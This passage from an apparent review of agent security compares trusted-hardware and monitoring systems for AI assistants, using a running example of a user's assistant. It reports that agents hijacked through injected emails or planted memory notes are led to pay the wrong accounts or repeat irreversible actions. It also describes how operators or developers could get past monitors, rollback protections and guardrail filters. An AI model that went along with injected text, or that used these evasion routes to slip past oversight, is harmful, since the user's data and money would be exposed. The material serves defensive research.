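| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The error message gives the model a chance to try something else, but the injected text is still in its context. With the smallest model, the policy would protect Alice's tax folder, but the plumber probably still wouldn't be paid.

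In tests with web tasks, each step took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter kind of isolation in which programs share one operating system. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. The policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

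The prototype, however, lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and the tests left out the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time, so the speed figures should hold. The security claim has less support, because the tests included no attempt to break out of an agent's level and reach the policy engine. The levels also depend on the memory ownership table that the Mior attack left partly blank, so an operator who can mount that attack could presumably get past them too.

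Omega's middle level runs on Linux and uses an orchestrator written in Python, which together contain far more code than anyone could verify in full. *Tether* (2026) is a smaller monitor for agents that use a command line. It watches their operating-system calls, translates them into simple actions such as "read" and "copy", and checks these with a policy engine verified in Lean. A developer could run a similar engine inside a TEE, but would still have to protect or trust the operating system beneath it.

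### Different things called attestation

In AgenTEE, the system for Arm processors by Abdollahi and colleagues, "attestation" has the same hardware sense as in Omega. The word has a different meaning in two other recent designs. AEGIS, which Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Attestation is All You Need*, produces signed records of what agents do on a supercomputer. AttestMCP, which Maloyan and Namiot (2026) propose in *Breaking the Protocol*, certifies what a tool server may do. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

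| System | What the evidence covers | What the system enforces | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Platform, agent, model, policy, request and answer | Rules on every tool call and message between agents | No attack succeeded in five scenarios |
| AgenTEE | Code of the agent, the model software and each app | Separation between them, without rules on tool calls | Under 5.15% added delay, no attack tests |
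| AEGIS | Files opened, connections made and programs started | Limits for each job, after a violation | Detected four kinds of attack in about half a second |
| AttestMCP | A server's permitted abilities and the sender of each message | Signed messages, and user approval for data flows between servers | Attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4% |

AgenTEE mainly protects companies from each other and from the user's device. The model's owner can put valuable weights on Alice's phone without letting the phone's operating system copy them. Alice has to trust that operating system, since her requests pass through it. An agent hijacked by an email can still misuse any app it has access to. The figure for added delay comes from a prototype board, because no commercial hardware was available. Even a model with one billion parameters took almost five minutes to produce a chatbot's reply on the board.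 Abdollahi and colleagues caution that results from the prototype can't be used to predict exact performance on future chips.

AEGIS doesn't use a TEE. A program on each machine records the agent's activity and sends a signed summary every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the limits for that job. If the job exceeds them, the response ranges from slowing it down to ending it and cancelling its credentials. The operator could falsify all this, because the design assumes that the operating system, the recording program and the job scheduler can be trusted.

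AEGIS also acts only after a leak has begun. Depending on the attack, a median of 50 to 519 bytes got out before detection. That hardly matters for a huge scientific dataset, but it is enough to expose a password or the total on Alice's tax return. AEGIS's advantage is that it compares agents with one another, so it can detect when one leaves data in a shared file for another to send out. In a controlled test, the limits and cross-agent checks caught three of the four attacks, and catching the fourth required matching against known injection text.

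AttestMCP's design relies on certificates from companies such as Anthropic, although Forough and colleagues list it as TEE-backed. In MCP, a tool server can claim abilities that nobody has checked, and it can ask the agent's model to process text that looks like a message from the user. AttestMCP addresses these weaknesses by requiring a certificate for the abilities and marking the text with the server's name. It adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

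Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024. Most of the attacks that still worked against AttestMCP used hostile text that an honest server had retrieved. AttestMCP helped most against attacks that spread from one server to another, cutting their success rate from 61.3% to 8.7%. In a separate comparison, forbidding all data flows between servers also gave 8.7%, but reduced completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. Prompting the user about each flow gave a success rate of 31.7% for attacks and 87.4% for tasks. AttestMCP prompts the user by default, so its better result must come partly from its other checks. It also assumes that users read every prompt carefully.

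A server can change after it has proved its identity. In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a provider that reverts to an older, vulnerable version of its software after the agent connects but before it calls a tool. Their system issues a short-lived permit for each risky call, tied to a recent check of the server's software. A gate on the server inspects the permit just before the tool runs. The system blocked every attack they tried and kept all the harmless tasks working, but it raised 95th-percentile latency by 25.7%. The main tests used simulated evidence about the server, and prompt injection was outside their scope.

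### Sealed memory and old copies

Omega encrypts each entry in an agent's long-term memory and adds a code that reveals any alteration, so the operator cannot read Alice's notes or write false ones. But the planted note passes this check because the assistant stored it in the normal way, and Omega then protects it just as it protects a true one.

Sealing notes is more useful if the seal also covers a label recording where each note came from. Omega's policy language has no conditions on where data came from, so a developer would have to add them.

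The operator can still replace the memory with an old copy, which decrypts correctly. The usual remedy is a counter that can only go up. Whenever the assistant writes to memory, the TEE raises the counter and seals the new number with the data. The TEE can then detect an old copy because its number is lower than the counter. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes this method for Intel's SGX, whose hardware prevents anyone from lowering the counter. Omega also uses a trusted counter.

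In *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal AI, the user's device keeps the request count. Suppose Alice told the assistant always to trust the plumber's emails and later withdrew that approval. The operator could try to bring the approval back by restoring last week's memory. The protected program accepts a request only if its number is exactly one higher than the record's, so it would reject Alice's next request, numbered 58, because the restored record is numbered 51. Keeping the counter in the cloud company's storage wouldn't work, even encrypted, because the operator could restore the old counter together with the old record.

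Old copies can also help attackers who don't control the server. Many agents save checkpoints and return to the latest one after a crash. In *ACRFence* (2026), a malicious tool crashes the agent just after an irreversible action. The restored agent has no record of the action and repeats it in a slightly different form. The agent duplicated the action in all ten trials with checkpoints and in none of the ten without them. A dishonest employee could also rewind an agent to reuse a single-use authorisation. This worked in both attempts, but failed once the server kept its own list of used authorisations.

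Protecting Alice from a double payment therefore requires a record outside the assistant, preferably at the bank. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 provide any rollback mechanism.

A strict counter can also block legitimate repairs. If Alice tries to remove the planted note by restoring a backup from before it arrived, the TEE will treat the backup as an attack. She has to add a new entry that marks the note as deleted, which works only if the memory software enforces deletions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems, including Graphiti and mem0, by storing a withdrawn policy together with its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some failed to record it, while others recorded it but still returned the old policy. Even an intact, up-to-date memory can therefore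 give the assistant an approval that Alice has withdrawn.

### When the combination is worth its cost

Alice needs both layers if she distrusts both the strangers who write to her and the people who run the server. If she keeps the assistant on her own computer or trusts the cloud company, the monitor alone gives her the same protection against hostile emails. If she only asks a model private questions, and the model has no tools or outside text, a TEE without a monitor may be enough. A hospital or bank that has to rent servers for confidential work could probably accept delays like Omega's, but it would still have to consider physical attacks on the hardware.

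She may also distrust the company that built the assistant, which could advertise a safety check without running it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a private agent and an open-source safety filter together in Amazon's version of a TEE. A user can verify, without seeing the developer's code, that the filter processed an answer. In tests, verification failed every time someone had altered the filter, the evidence or the answer. Users still have to trust Amazon's hypervisor.

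Generating answers and running the filter took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 a month instead of $7.50 if run continuously. A service with thousands of users can easily spread that cost among them, but it's a lot for one person's assistant.

The user gets proof that the filter ran, but not that it classified the content correctly. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the tests. A malicious developer can also study the open-source filter and design an agent to fool it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

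### Mistakes that neither layer corrects

Hardware can show that a policy is the one Alice chose, but not that the policy is good. If her policy lets the assistant pay whatever account appears on an invoice, Omega will let it pay the thief and still give Alice a valid signed report. *Agenra* notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. AEGIS has the same weakness when the limits for a job are too loose. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because the TEE protects them from the operator just as it protects correct ones.

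Finally, neither layer controls data that has already left. Once Alice's tax return is on her accountant's computer, its safety depends on the accountant. Sending data only to attested agents with their own policies would extend the protection by one step, but Forough and colleagues describe longer chains as an open problem. Alice's assistant can check the accountant's agent, and that agent can check a tax-filing service, but no current TEE can combine the two checks into evidence about the whole chain. Even if it could, the evidence would identify the code at each step but wouldn't show that Alice had authorised the final action.
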